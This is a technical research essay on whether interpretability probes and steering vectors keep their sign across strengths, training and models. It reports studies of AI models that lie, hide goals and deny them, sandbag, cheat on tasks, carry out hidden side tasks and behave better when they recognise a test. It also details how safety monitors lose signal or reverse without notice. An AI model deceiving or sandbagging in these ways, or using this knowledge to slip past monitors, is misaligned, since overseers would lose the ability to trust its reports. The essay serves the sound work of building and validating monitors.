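The art feature's effect rises almost steadily with steering strength. The metaphysics feature's effect drops at +1000, but the loop detector flagged 88.9% of the outputs at that strength, so the drop comes from the text breaking down rather than from a reversal.

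They then generated 12,000 texts to test the 50 features most closely tied to the model's introspective style, using a rule for detecting clean switches that they had fixed in advance. The only feature it flagged was a false alarm. The steered text was a string of words separated by commas, which the loop detector missed because no word appeared twice in a row.

The rule also required the steered text to be reasonably probable according to the unsteered model. This was counterproductive, because repetitive text is easier to predict than a coherent new voice. The comma-separated text was 1.3 times as surprising as normal text, well within the limit of 2, but the contemplative voice was 6.8 times as surprising and failed.

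In a follow-up, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked the ten sets of steered outputs whose vocabulary had changed most without triggering a somewhat stricter detector. Automated reviewers judged all ten degenerate. The contemplative outputs from the original example had ranked second on this measure, so the verdict apparently applies to them too.

These results don't show that coherent switches are rare. Qwen's text is already repetitive at the strengths that change its style, so the search had little chance of finding one. Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B stayed coherent at strengths that changed their style, but nobody has run the 50-feature search on them.

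### Telling a reversal from a breakdown

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, gives an example of a loss of coherence that looks like a reversal. A vector meant to induce a behaviour in OLMo-2-7B, working as an agent with tools, had an effect of 0.995 at strength 30 and −0.005 at strength 43. But only 23% of outputs were coherent at the lower strength, and 1% at the higher. A curve fitted through these points put the vector's half-way strength at 37, in the middle of the collapse. By that estimate, the agent needed about 20 more units of steering than the same model in chat, whereas the measured points suggested about 4 fewer. Pinto excluded the case, although it was the largest effect of its kind in the study.

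The pattern is common. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and traits. The target trait typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance dropped towards zero. A trait score that falls along with coherence and relevance is no reason to think the vector has changed sign.

Coherence therefore needs its own curve and more than one measure, because a loop detector and a measure of lexical diversity catch different failures. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three Qwen features together at strength 500, the detector flagged none of the outputs on practical tasks, but their lexical diversity was 0.35 of normal. Subtracting the same features at strength 1000 left diversity at 0.95 across all prompts, while the detector flagged 30.6% of the outputs. *Information-Theoretic Design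 of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) joins the points of a curve only where a fluency score stays above 4.0, which is a useful plotting convention.

Dropping the broken outputs and averaging the rest is riskier. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), software could parse only 72% to 77% of the outputs at the highest strength, so the results there describe only those outputs. If 72% of outputs can be parsed and half of these show a behaviour, the rate across all outputs could be from 36% to 64%. An apparent reversal smaller than that range could come entirely from which outputs were dropped.

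The scorer should also sort the outputs that remain readable into at least four categories: the act itself, explicit refusal, ordinary work on the task, and inaction, in which the model neither refuses nor makes progress. Adding and subtracting the credential feature both made the act less common, but the model refused when the feature was added and did ordinary work when it was subtracted. A single rate would have hidden that difference. Related harms also need a category, as the anger result shows.

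### What to use as a random control

The usual control for general disturbance is to steer with random directions of matched size, but this is informative only with enough of them. If the real direction were no different from $K$ random ones, it would still have the largest effect of the expected sign with probability $1/(K+1)$. The chance of a false positive is therefore 17% with five random directions and 5% with 19.

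Matching the size takes some care when several features are involved. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three features at once, each at strength 500. The length of the sum of three unit vectors is

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(c_{12} + c_{13} + c_{23})}$$

where each $c$ is the cosine between two of them. Their cosines were −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, which gives 1.91 and a total push of about 956. The fair comparison is thus a single direction at a strength of about 1000, not 500.

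At that size, the two kinds of steering damaged the text differently. Subtracting the three features sometimes produced recipes and repair instructions that kept their layout but were full of invented codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for 50 random directions, and on closer reading most of those six were false alarms. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. So the size of the push doesn't explain this failure. The loop detector alone would have given the opposite ranking, since it flagged 4.2% of the outputs with the three features subtracted and 8.5% of those with random directions.

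Random directions can also be too weak a control. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted five other sets of three features, chosen because they were active on ordinary tasks but unrelated to philosophy, none of the 360 outputs contained the invented codes, but the loop detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of them, depending on the set. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting a single feature triggered the detector on 12.5% of practical tasks, while random directions of matched size never did. A feature may therefore have a larger effect than random directions because the model uses it heavily, whatever its label.

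A stricter control uses directions that the model uses but that are unrelated to the behaviour. OpenAI compared its results with the typical range of effects from randomly chosen SAE features. In a test of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, Anthropic built control vectors from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". If a feature has a larger effect than both random directions and unrelated features at the same strength, there is much stronger evidence for its sign.

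### Choosing the strengths

Raw steering strengths are hard to compare across models because activations differ in length. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, the average activation length was about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so a strength of 10 is trivial in Qwen and large in Llama. Dividing the strength by this average makes sweeps easier to compare, but differences remain. Pinto found that the strengths needed for half of the maximum effect in chat differed by a factor of 479 across six cases before this correction and by a factor of 22 after it.

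Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the model still works properly, then searching below it for the strongest effect within a set limit on lost quality. To establish a sign, the search should also cover negative strengths, with a separate limit, because models often tolerate one direction better than the other. Several of the tested strengths should be close to zero, where damage is smallest, and more should be added wherever two neighbouring points imply different signs. In its tests on evaluation awareness, Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 times the average activation length in the middle layer, roughly the highest it could use before odd outputs became noticeable.

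The sweep should also be run in the setting where the vector will be used. Pinto compared chat with agent tasks in the same models and found that, in agent tasks, the curve of effect against strength shifted toward higher strengths for some models and lower strengths for others. To reach half of the full effect, Llama-3.1-8B needed a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 in agent tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 33.0 in chat and 20.6 in agent tasks. In all five cases where Pinto could compare effect sizes, the vector had a larger effect in agent tasks than in chat at some strengths and a smaller effect at others.

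If the curve changes direction, such a shift can change the sign of the effect. Suppose the coding assistant in the invented example reaches every point on its curve at 62% of the strength it needs in chat. Pinto measured that figure for the half-way point in Gemma-3-12B. A strength of +0.10, which had no net effect on deletions in chat, would then act like +0.16 and suppress them, mostly through refusals. A strength of +0.03, which might look too weak to matter in chat, would act like +0.05, where deletions peak.

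## Repeating the checks after further training and on other models

A direction's sign is measured on one set of weights. Those weights change when developers post-train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat assistant, and they change again with later updates. After any of these changes, the direction may track its property differently or have a different effect when added to the model's activations.

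### Features whose effects changed during post-training

Anthropic studied such changes in Claude Mythos Preview by collecting transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cutting each one just before the bad action, and having both the base model and the final model continue it. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The comparison is rough because the transcripts may already have contained hints of misbehaviour that the base model simply continued.

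The researchers then tried to trace these differences to individual features but mostly could not. Steering showed that the effects of individual features often changed over post-training. An SAE feature's effect on behaviour also had no clear correlation with how much its activation had shifted.

Some simple algebra shows what this rules out. Suppose a feature with average activation $a$ adds $e \cdot a$ to the rate of a bad behaviour, where $e$ is its effect per unit. If training changes both numbers, the feature's contribution changes by

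$$e_1 a_1 - e_0 a_0 = e_0\,(a_1 - a_0) + a_1\,(e_1 - e_0)$$

A "bad" feature can become more active and still contribute less to the behaviour, because its effect per unit of activation can also change. If the activation rises from 2 to 3 while the effect falls from +4 percentage points per unit to −1, the contribution goes from +8 points to −3. So a rise or fall in the activation of a feature named for cheating isn't evidence that the model cheats more or less, unless someone has measured the feature's effect again in the new model.

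The system card does not report how many features changed, or whether any reversed sign or only changed in strength. The lack of correlation may also be partly noise, since the effect of adding a feature at a chosen strength can differ from its effect at natural levels.

For some behaviours, Anthropic got better results from the much simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour. This turned up examples that had directly reinforced it. A developer who wants to know why a behaviour became more common should probably try this before interpreting shifts in features.

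### Truth directions before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama models on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes fitted on ordinary kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one.

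All of these values are above 0.5, so the signal weakened but did not reverse. If the scores follow bell curves, the gap between the two classes shrank from about 0.9 times the spread within a class to 0.4 and 0.3 times. The gap would have to fall below zero for the reading sign to change. The drop depends partly on how the probe is fitted. In two Qwen models, it appeared only with stronger regularisation, a setting that keeps the probe's weights small.

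Ying and colleagues fitted separate probes in the base and chat versions, so their figures don't show whether a probe fitted on the base version still works when applied unchanged to the chat version. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They took a difference-of-means truth direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the fully post-trained instruct version. On six sets of simple statements, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe fitted on the instruct model, and on three sets it was higher. Adding the base model's direction also changed the instruct model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as well as adding the instruct model's own direction. The direction therefore kept its sign after post-training, both as a probe and as a steering vector, at least for simple statements.

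The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues added refusal directions from three versions of the model to make the instruct version refuse harmless requests, and removed them to stop it refusing harmful ones.

| Source of the refusal direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | Refusals of harmful requests after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 98% |
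| Instruct version | 100% | 1% |
| Intermediate version, partly post-trained | 98% | 36% |
| Base version | 8% | 95% |

Only the results for harmless requests bear on the sign, because removing a direction from an activation gives the same result for $v$ and $-v$. Adding the base version's direction changed refusals slightly in the intended way, so it had lost most of its effect but had not reversed. A developer who relied on it would still have had almost no control over refusals.

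### A readout that stays perfect until late in training

The clearest reversal during training comes from Jayabahu's ally and rival game. In three reinforcement learning runs of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 36 to 41 checkpoints, the ally-fitted probe had a truth AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer from the lowest deception rates (3% to 8% of rival trials) up to at least 90%. This included a model that lied to rivals on 53% of trials.

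The AUROC then collapsed, first dropping below 1.000 at deception rates of 93.8%, 98.6% and 96.9% in the three runs. In the first run, it was 0.828 at a deception rate of 95.9% and 0.372 at 96.4%, and it later reached zero. In the other two, it fell below 0.1 within two checkpoints of the first drop. Truth remained readable at middle layers throughout, with scores between 0.86 and 1.000.

The collapse in AUROC may look more sudden than the change inside the model. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it hardly moves while the two classes are far apart. Suppose training moves the gap between the classes steadily from +10 to −10 times the spread within a class over 20 checkpoints. AUROC will stay above 0.98 until the gap has shrunk to +3 and will be below 0.02 once it reaches −3, so nearly all of the fall happens over six checkpoints. If this is what happened in the game, logging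 the gap at every checkpoint would give an earlier warning than logging AUROC. Logging the gap requires no extra computation, so it is worth doing even if this explanation is wrong.

Jayabahu tried to predict inversion from behaviour alone across different models and prompts, but failed. A Mistral-7B model instructed to deceive lied on every rival trial, yet its probe scored 0.970, while probes on other models with the same deception rate scored 0.000. The model's confidence in its answers didn't predict inversion either. Mistral was more confident on rival trials than the Llama model whose refitted probe inverted under the most forceful wording.

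Mistral is an imperfect counterexample because it told allies the truth on only 53% of trials. Among models that told the truth to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals, every ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or lower. But inversion doesn't require such reliable lying. The probe on the instructed Gemma-2-9B also inverted, though that model told about a fifth of rivals the truth, so the test is still worth running on models with a low deception rate. One training or sampling run may not be enough, since three seeds of an instructed Qwen 7B model gave scores of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531.

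Outside this game, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) tested deception probes outside the domain they were fitted on. Their average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not target the probes.

### Smaller updates to a monitored model

Most updates to a deployed model are smaller than full post-training. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that frozen monitors mostly keep working after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, but often degrade after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning trains only a small set of added weights. The monitored information usually remains in the activations, but the old direction no longer lines up with it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points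 of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after the model received a small amount of training to refuse harmful requests, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

These are again losses of signal, but they are easy to miss because a degraded monitor keeps producing scores. An update may also make its alarm threshold wrong. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) recommends resetting the threshold on harmless reference prompts, which brings the false-alarm rate back to its target.

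Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts can't detect or correct a reversed sign, because it uses no harmful examples. Suppose that an update reverses a monitor so that its AUROC is 0.1, and the developer resets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false-alarm rate will be 1%, as intended, but if the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves with equal spread, the monitor will flag only about 2 in every 100,000 harmful prompts. The developer therefore needs labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts after any change to the weights.

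### Carrying a sign to another model

Switching to a different model is a larger change than further training, and steering methods that work on one model often fail on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, function vectors, averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. Adding the sum of these averages to the activations should make the model do the task without examples.

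With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. An extensive search over settings raised this to 52%. Task vectors, a related method that replaces an activation instead of adding to it, reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, attention head counts, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, but found no pattern that explained the failures. A developer therefore can't tell from a model's specifications whether a method will work on it.

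These failures don't show that any vector reversed. The measure is accuracy, which can't fall below zero, so an antonym vector that made the model give synonyms would score the same as one that did nothing.

The third method, DoLa, comes closer to a change of sign because its effect reversed between two models. It aims to make answers more truthful by favouring tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the score of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama from 0.26 to 0.32 but lowered that of Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. However, DoLa adds no direction whose sign could be checked.

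Other comparisons between models mostly find that an effect differs in strength. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) applied the same fixed protocol across models to mathematical errors in which the model had written a minus sign instead of a plus. Removing a direction for the written sign corrected between 28% and 39% of these errors on determinants in Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, but only 3% in Phi.

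The evidence on model size is mixed, and the two results here are about the strength of steering, not a change in its sign. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger models. By contrast, Billa found that the average effect grew about 3.4-fold between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters in the Pythia models.

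Clear cases of a concept's steering sign differing between models are hard to find. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) has one possible example among its controls. The study steered a Llama and a Qwen model with a vector for a target task and with four comparison vectors of the same size. The target vector worked in both models. The comparison vectors' effects ranged from −0.316 to 0.085 in Llama. In Qwen, all four effects were positive, and three exceeded the target vector's. If the comparison vectors correspond across the two models, at least one changed sign. But they weren't meant to produce the target behaviour, so the results are better evidence of Qwen responding less selectively to steering than of a concept's sign differing between models.

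Peaceful and calm vectors had opposite effects in two Claude models, which may be another case of a sign changing between models, but the tasks and vectors differed too. Marks and Tegmark give a clearer example for signs read from activations. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions depending on whether they said one number was larger or smaller than another, but this did not happen in the 70-billion-parameter version.

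Few studies have looked for such reversals, so the shortage of examples is only weak evidence that they are rare. Torop and colleagues found inverted vectors in all three of their models, but they searched each model separately. An attention head in Gemma has no natural counterpart in Qwen, so their results can't show whether the "same" vector changes sign between models. A direct test would be to build vectors for many concepts from the same texts in several models, then add and subtract each vector while the models answer the same questions.

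### What to rerun after each change

The table gives a minimum schedule. It assumes that the developer has kept the labelled examples, the steering questions and the original results.

| Change | Rerun | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation only | Frozen probe's AUROC in each context, false-alarm rate, and steering at the strength in use | Feature names, unless a result has moved |
| New checkpoint | Frozen and refitted probes in each context, steering in both directions with controls, effects on individual inputs, and alarm threshold | Test examples and questions |
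| New SAE on the same model | Naming, reading sign and effect sign of every new feature | Existing probes and steering vectors |
| New chat template | Token position, frozen probe in each context, and a short steering sweep | SAE and its feature directions |
| Different size or family | Everything, starting with the fit | Test examples and questions |

Training a new SAE does not change the model, so a direction from the old SAE still has the same effect when added, and a developer can keep using it without retesting. The new SAE's features need their own tests, even if they have the same names as old ones. After a new checkpoint, the old SAE may still describe the activations well, but Anthropic's results show that its features may have different effects.

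New checkpoints often come with a new chat template, so it helps to test the new weights and the new template separately. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) did this when it swapped steering vectors between versions of Llama-3.1-8B, giving the instruct version the same template as the base model. If a sign changes under the old template, the new weights caused the change. A sign that changes only under the new template may mean that the probe is being applied to a different token.

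The first test after an update can be small if it is only meant to catch a full reversal. With 20 positive and 20 negative examples, a drop in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.05 is unmistakable. A weakening like the drop from 0.74 to 0.62 in Ying and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model is much harder to detect. With two independent samples of 20 examples per class, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, as large as the drop itself. With 100 per class it is about 0.05, so the drop is just over two standard errors. Using the same examples before and after the update usually reduces the error further.

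## Deciding whether a feature may inform a safety decision

Few developers have the resources to repeat every check after every update, so they need to know what each one can detect. The table compares eight checks. Its resource estimates are rough and based on the experiments and calculations in earlier sections.

| Check | Reversal it catches | Reversal it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples | An arbitrary sign from an unsupervised method | Any reversal outside the fitting conditions | Almost nothing |
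| Fitting on disagreeing labels | A probe that follows a proxy, such as the requested answer | Proxies nobody thought to separate | Labelled bad cases, and up to 2,500 trials for 25 useful ones if the model nearly always obeys |
| Frozen probe across contexts | A reading that reverses with negation, topic or conversation turn | Reversals in contexts left out of the test | About 100 labelled examples per context |
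| Effects on individual inputs | Steering that works on average but backfires on some inputs | Reversals confined to a small group of inputs | 60 inputs for a 5% bound, and up to 200 runs per input |
| Responses of later attention heads | A good detector that suppresses its concept when added | About a fifth of cases, even among clear ones | Seconds per steering strength |
| Strength sweep in both directions | An effect that changes sign with strength | Reversals on individual inputs or in other settings | About 700 runs for seven strengths |
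| Random directions | General disturbance that looks like a reversal | A real effect with the wrong name | 19 extra directions for a 5% false-positive rate |
| Retesting after training | A sign that changed with the weights | Whatever the original tests missed | The original runs again, but few new labels |

Held-out accuracy is the easiest check to run but the least informative about sign. When Jayabahu compared a frozen probe with a refitted one, both were perfect on held-out ally trials, yet their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.986 and 0.080. Fitting on examples where the labels disagree is much better, but the researcher also has to score those examples separately, because Lu's balanced correctness direction still ranked them in reverse.

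None of the reading checks can replace a steering check. In the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on both roles ranked the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at 1.35 times the typical activation length. Jayabahu steered the instructed version of the model at layer 32 on rival trials whose true bit was 1. With the direction fitted on both roles, the share of truthful answers ranged from 0.365 to 0.524. The ally-fitted direction shifted the answers more, with a range from 0.161 to 0.929, although it was a far worse truth probe. Both directions may have just pushed the model towards answering 1, since Jayabahu added the same amount on every trial.

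A monitor that never changes the model therefore needs the first three checks and retesting. A steering vector needs the other checks in the table, even if its AUROC is high.

### What a wrong sign does to a monitor

Suppose that a monitor scores conversations, and that the scores of harmless and bad ones follow bell curves of equal width. We can measure scores in standard deviations from the harmless mean. The mean score of the bad conversations is then

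$$s = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. An alarm threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless conversations and a share $\Phi(s - 2.33)$ of the bad ones.

With an AUROC of 0.986, $s$ is 3.11 and the monitor catches about 78% of bad conversations. If the AUROC is 0.08, $s$ is −1.99 and the monitor catches about 8 in a million, while random scores would catch 1%.

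It would be hard to tell the two monitors apart by the number of alarms. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are bad, the good monitor raises about 1,077 alarms, of which 78 are correct. The reversed monitor raises 999, all false. Because most alarms are false in both cases, a reviewer who finds no bad conversations in the first dozen alarms has learned very little about whether the sign is reversed.

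Low scores do more damage than missing alarms, because people take them as good news. A bad conversation is

$$e^{\,sx - s^2/2}$$

times as likely as a harmless one to get a score of $x$. For the good monitor, a score of −2 is about 62,000 times less likely from a bad conversation. A developer who had put the chance of trouble at 10% would consider the matter settled. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the monitor is reversed in this context, with an AUROC of 0.08. A reversed monitor would make the same score 7.4 times *more* likely from a bad conversation. Averaged over the two possibilities, the ratio is about 0.74, and the developer's 10% should fall only to about 7.6%. Even a modest doubt about the sign removes nearly all of the reassurance, and at still lower scores the reassurance turns into a warning.

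Reviewers can easily expose a reversed monitor by also reading some of the conversations it scores lowest. In the example, 37 of the 100 bad conversations would score lower than 99% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who read 100 conversations chosen at random from all those scoring this low would find at least one bad one about 97% of the time. With the good monitor, almost no bad conversations would score this low. This check only works if the reviewer can recognise a bad conversation from its text, which may not be possible with a well-told lie.

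### The case for relying on probes

This would matter less if well-made probes rarely failed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for such probes in *Telling FIBS*, where they set out to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. This category is narrower than deception because it excludes misleading truths, but it avoids many of the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues described.

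Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. In about three-quarters of them, the model gives a true or false answer and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?". "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, and the reverse holds for "No", so a probe can't succeed by detecting only the first lie or only the last word. The data separate labels much as fitting on allies and rivals did in Jayabahu's game, but on a far larger scale.

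To test the probes, the researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and, in some runs, also told them to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No", which cancels anything about the context that raises both scores equally. The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on BashArena tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

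The gap was wider at the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large language model. Hollinsworth and colleagues set every detector's threshold on the test data, so the comparison is fair, but a deployed probe might raise more false alarms than this.

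Lies that can't be detected from the text alone are a harder test for probes. On politically sensitive questions put to models developed in China, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 98% in every model except the smallest. The test included only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so we don't know how well the probes would do on half-truths.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on eight "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular fault. Each pursued a hidden goal and denied having it. The probe had to separate these false denials from true denials of goals that the model didn't have. Its AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five organisms, 81% and 83% for two with goals related to gender, and 63% for one called "math-sandbagger". Its median AUROC was 90.8%, against 91.3% for a much simpler method that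 compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying a lie. So the probe could detect something that the visible text did not show, but in this test it had no advantage over the model's own output probabilities.

### One organism at 63 per cent

Hollinsworth and colleagues investigated the 63% AUROC before deciding whether the probe had failed. They did this partly with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They concluded that the organism did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal when asked. If it did not, its denial was not a lie, and the probe was right not to flag it. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 93%.

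Checking the label before blaming the probe was sensible, and using a second instrument makes the conclusion more credible. But the 93% has another possible explanation. When the example is in view, the denial contradicts something in the transcript, and the probe was trained on contradictions of that kind. The rise may show that the probe can detect this lie when the evidence is in the transcript, but not what the model believed when the evidence was absent. The definition is also risky because, if every missed lie can be reclassified as a sincere error, no result counts against the probe. Each reclassification therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the probe.

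A low score can depend heavily on context, as the eighth organism shows. Its training made it steer GPU questions towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. For these users, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 99.7% and caught 94% of the false ones at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a free-tier user, the AUROC was 75% and the probe caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different persona for free users, and that this persona "believes" its denial. An auditor who tested only the free tier would have seen low scores even though the model had the goal when serving enterprise customers.

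These two results also test the bell-curve formula. At 2% false alarms, it predicts a catch rate of 97% for an AUROC of 99.7%, close to the measured 94%. For an AUROC of 75%, it predicts 14%, but the probe caught only 2%. Developers should measure the catch rate at the threshold they intend to use and treat the formula as a rough guide.

### When the test data look different

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) had less success with smaller probes on a smaller model. They fitted deception probes to Llama-3.1-8B using 306 true facts, each placed after an honest and a deceptive system prompt. Three of their five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts, and four stayed above 0.95 on a new set where honest and deceptive examples again differed only in the system prompt. On a role-playing set where the answers themselves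 differed, the best AUROC was 0.706. The AUROC of probes for high-stakes situations fell by between 0.20 and 0.28 from synthetic prompts to real conversations.

These results show a loss of signal rather than a reversal, and scale may explain much of it. Bajwa and Poesio note that an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.964 on the same role-playing set. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and that adding training examples kept helping up to the full 153,000. The two papers are compatible. A probe fitted to a large model with a large, varied dataset can work well on new tasks, but a perfect held-out score on a narrow dataset is no evidence that a probe will do so.

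Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy probes illustrate why examples where agreement and sycophancy differ need their own score. A sycophantic reply agrees with a user's false claim. To stop the probes from merely detecting agreement, they made 29% of the negative examples honest agreements with true claims, but they didn't report how the probes ranked those examples. A detector that responded only to agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% of negatives that disagree with the user and tie with the other 29%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The probes' best score on a new subject, mathematics, was 0.879, which is barely better than detecting agreement if the mathematics set has the same mix.

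They also steered in both directions and found a small reversal. They measured how far steering shifted the model's own judgment of whether a transcript was deceptive, where 1 equals the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. When the strength of a logistic-regression direction went from −2 to +2, the shift went from +0.087 to −0.087 on the set where the same kind of probe detected deception with an AUROC above 0.95. An effect this small could come from general disturbance, and steering hardly changed the model's written replies on that set. On sycophancy, the model's judgments and its replies moved in opposite directions. At a strength of +1, the difference-of-means direction made the model less inclined to call a transcript sycophantic, while a judge's sycophancy score for the model's own replies rose from about 1 to over 9 out of 10. The replies also lost much of their coherence.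 A developer has to decide in advance whether "more sycophantic" refers to what the model detects or what it writes.

### What developers trust these monitors with

Developers have a reason to use even imperfect internal monitors. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Goodfire, which also develops interpretability tools, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that models show a clear internal signal when they game the way a task is scored, and describes probes that detect it in real time.

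Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on translations of a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's update says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That level of trust seems right given the evidence above. A probe with an AUROC of 98.7% is a valuable extra detector, but its errors are hard to predict in untested contexts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method behind the text translations. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. One advantage of a sentence over a bare direction is that it has no plus or minus sign to get wrong. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions,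 and a reader can't tell from a phrase such as "concern about deletion consequences" whether the concern will make the model stop.

### Subtracting evaluation awareness

Safety assessments now also use steering as evidence. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the test is a poor predictor of its behaviour in ordinary use. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic therefore tried to suppress this recognition and see what changed.

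Evaluation awareness was already difficult to read from a model's activations. Using text descriptions of activations, Anthropic found signs of it in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated safety audits, mostly without any mention in the output. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign. In real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed signs of it. A difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and correlated only weakly with the judgments based on text descriptions, so the results of each method are limited evidence for those of the other.

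For the steering test, Anthropic built three vectors from matched prompts. One contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the last contrasted agents that act differently when observed with agents that don't. The researchers subtracted the vectors, scaled to 0.1 times the average activation length. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. Cooperation with human misuse increased most, while deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less often than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

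The control vectors, made from unrelated sentence pairs such as the one about a train, had smaller or non-significant effects, so it is unlikely that steering with an arbitrary vector of that size would have produced the increase. But this doesn't establish that awareness of tests was the cause. Prompts about recognising a test may also contain suspicion of the user, and a less suspicious model might help with misuse whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A vector for suspicion in clearly real situations would be a stricter control.

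Subtracting the vectors without also adding them leaves another question open. In terms of the odd and even parts of the curve, this test measures

$$g(-\alpha) - g(0) = \text{even}(\alpha) - \text{odd}(\alpha)$$

Suppose subtracting the vectors raises misuse by 4 percentage points. If awareness restrains the model, we would expect adding them to lower misuse, perhaps by 4 points. But if adding them also raises misuse by 4 points, then disturbing these directions makes the model less careful whether we add or subtract the vectors. This is a practical concern, because the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced a credential search both when added and when subtracted.

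Subtracting a fixed amount of awareness isn't the same as removing it, even if Anthropic only needed to know what happens when awareness is removed. If most turns contain no awareness, as in the audits, subtraction mostly pushes activations past "unaware" into a range with no clear meaning. Bajwa and Poesio make the same point about their own negative strengths, which push the model away from a property it already lacks. Comparing the effect on transcripts with and without detected awareness would help. If misuse rose equally in both groups, lost awareness would be a poor explanation.

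The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so its result also needed repeating on the final version. It supports the modest claim that subtracting these vectors made the early version more willing to help with misuse in these audits.

### Later system cards

Later Anthropic models recognise tests more often, so the sign of the effect matters more. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

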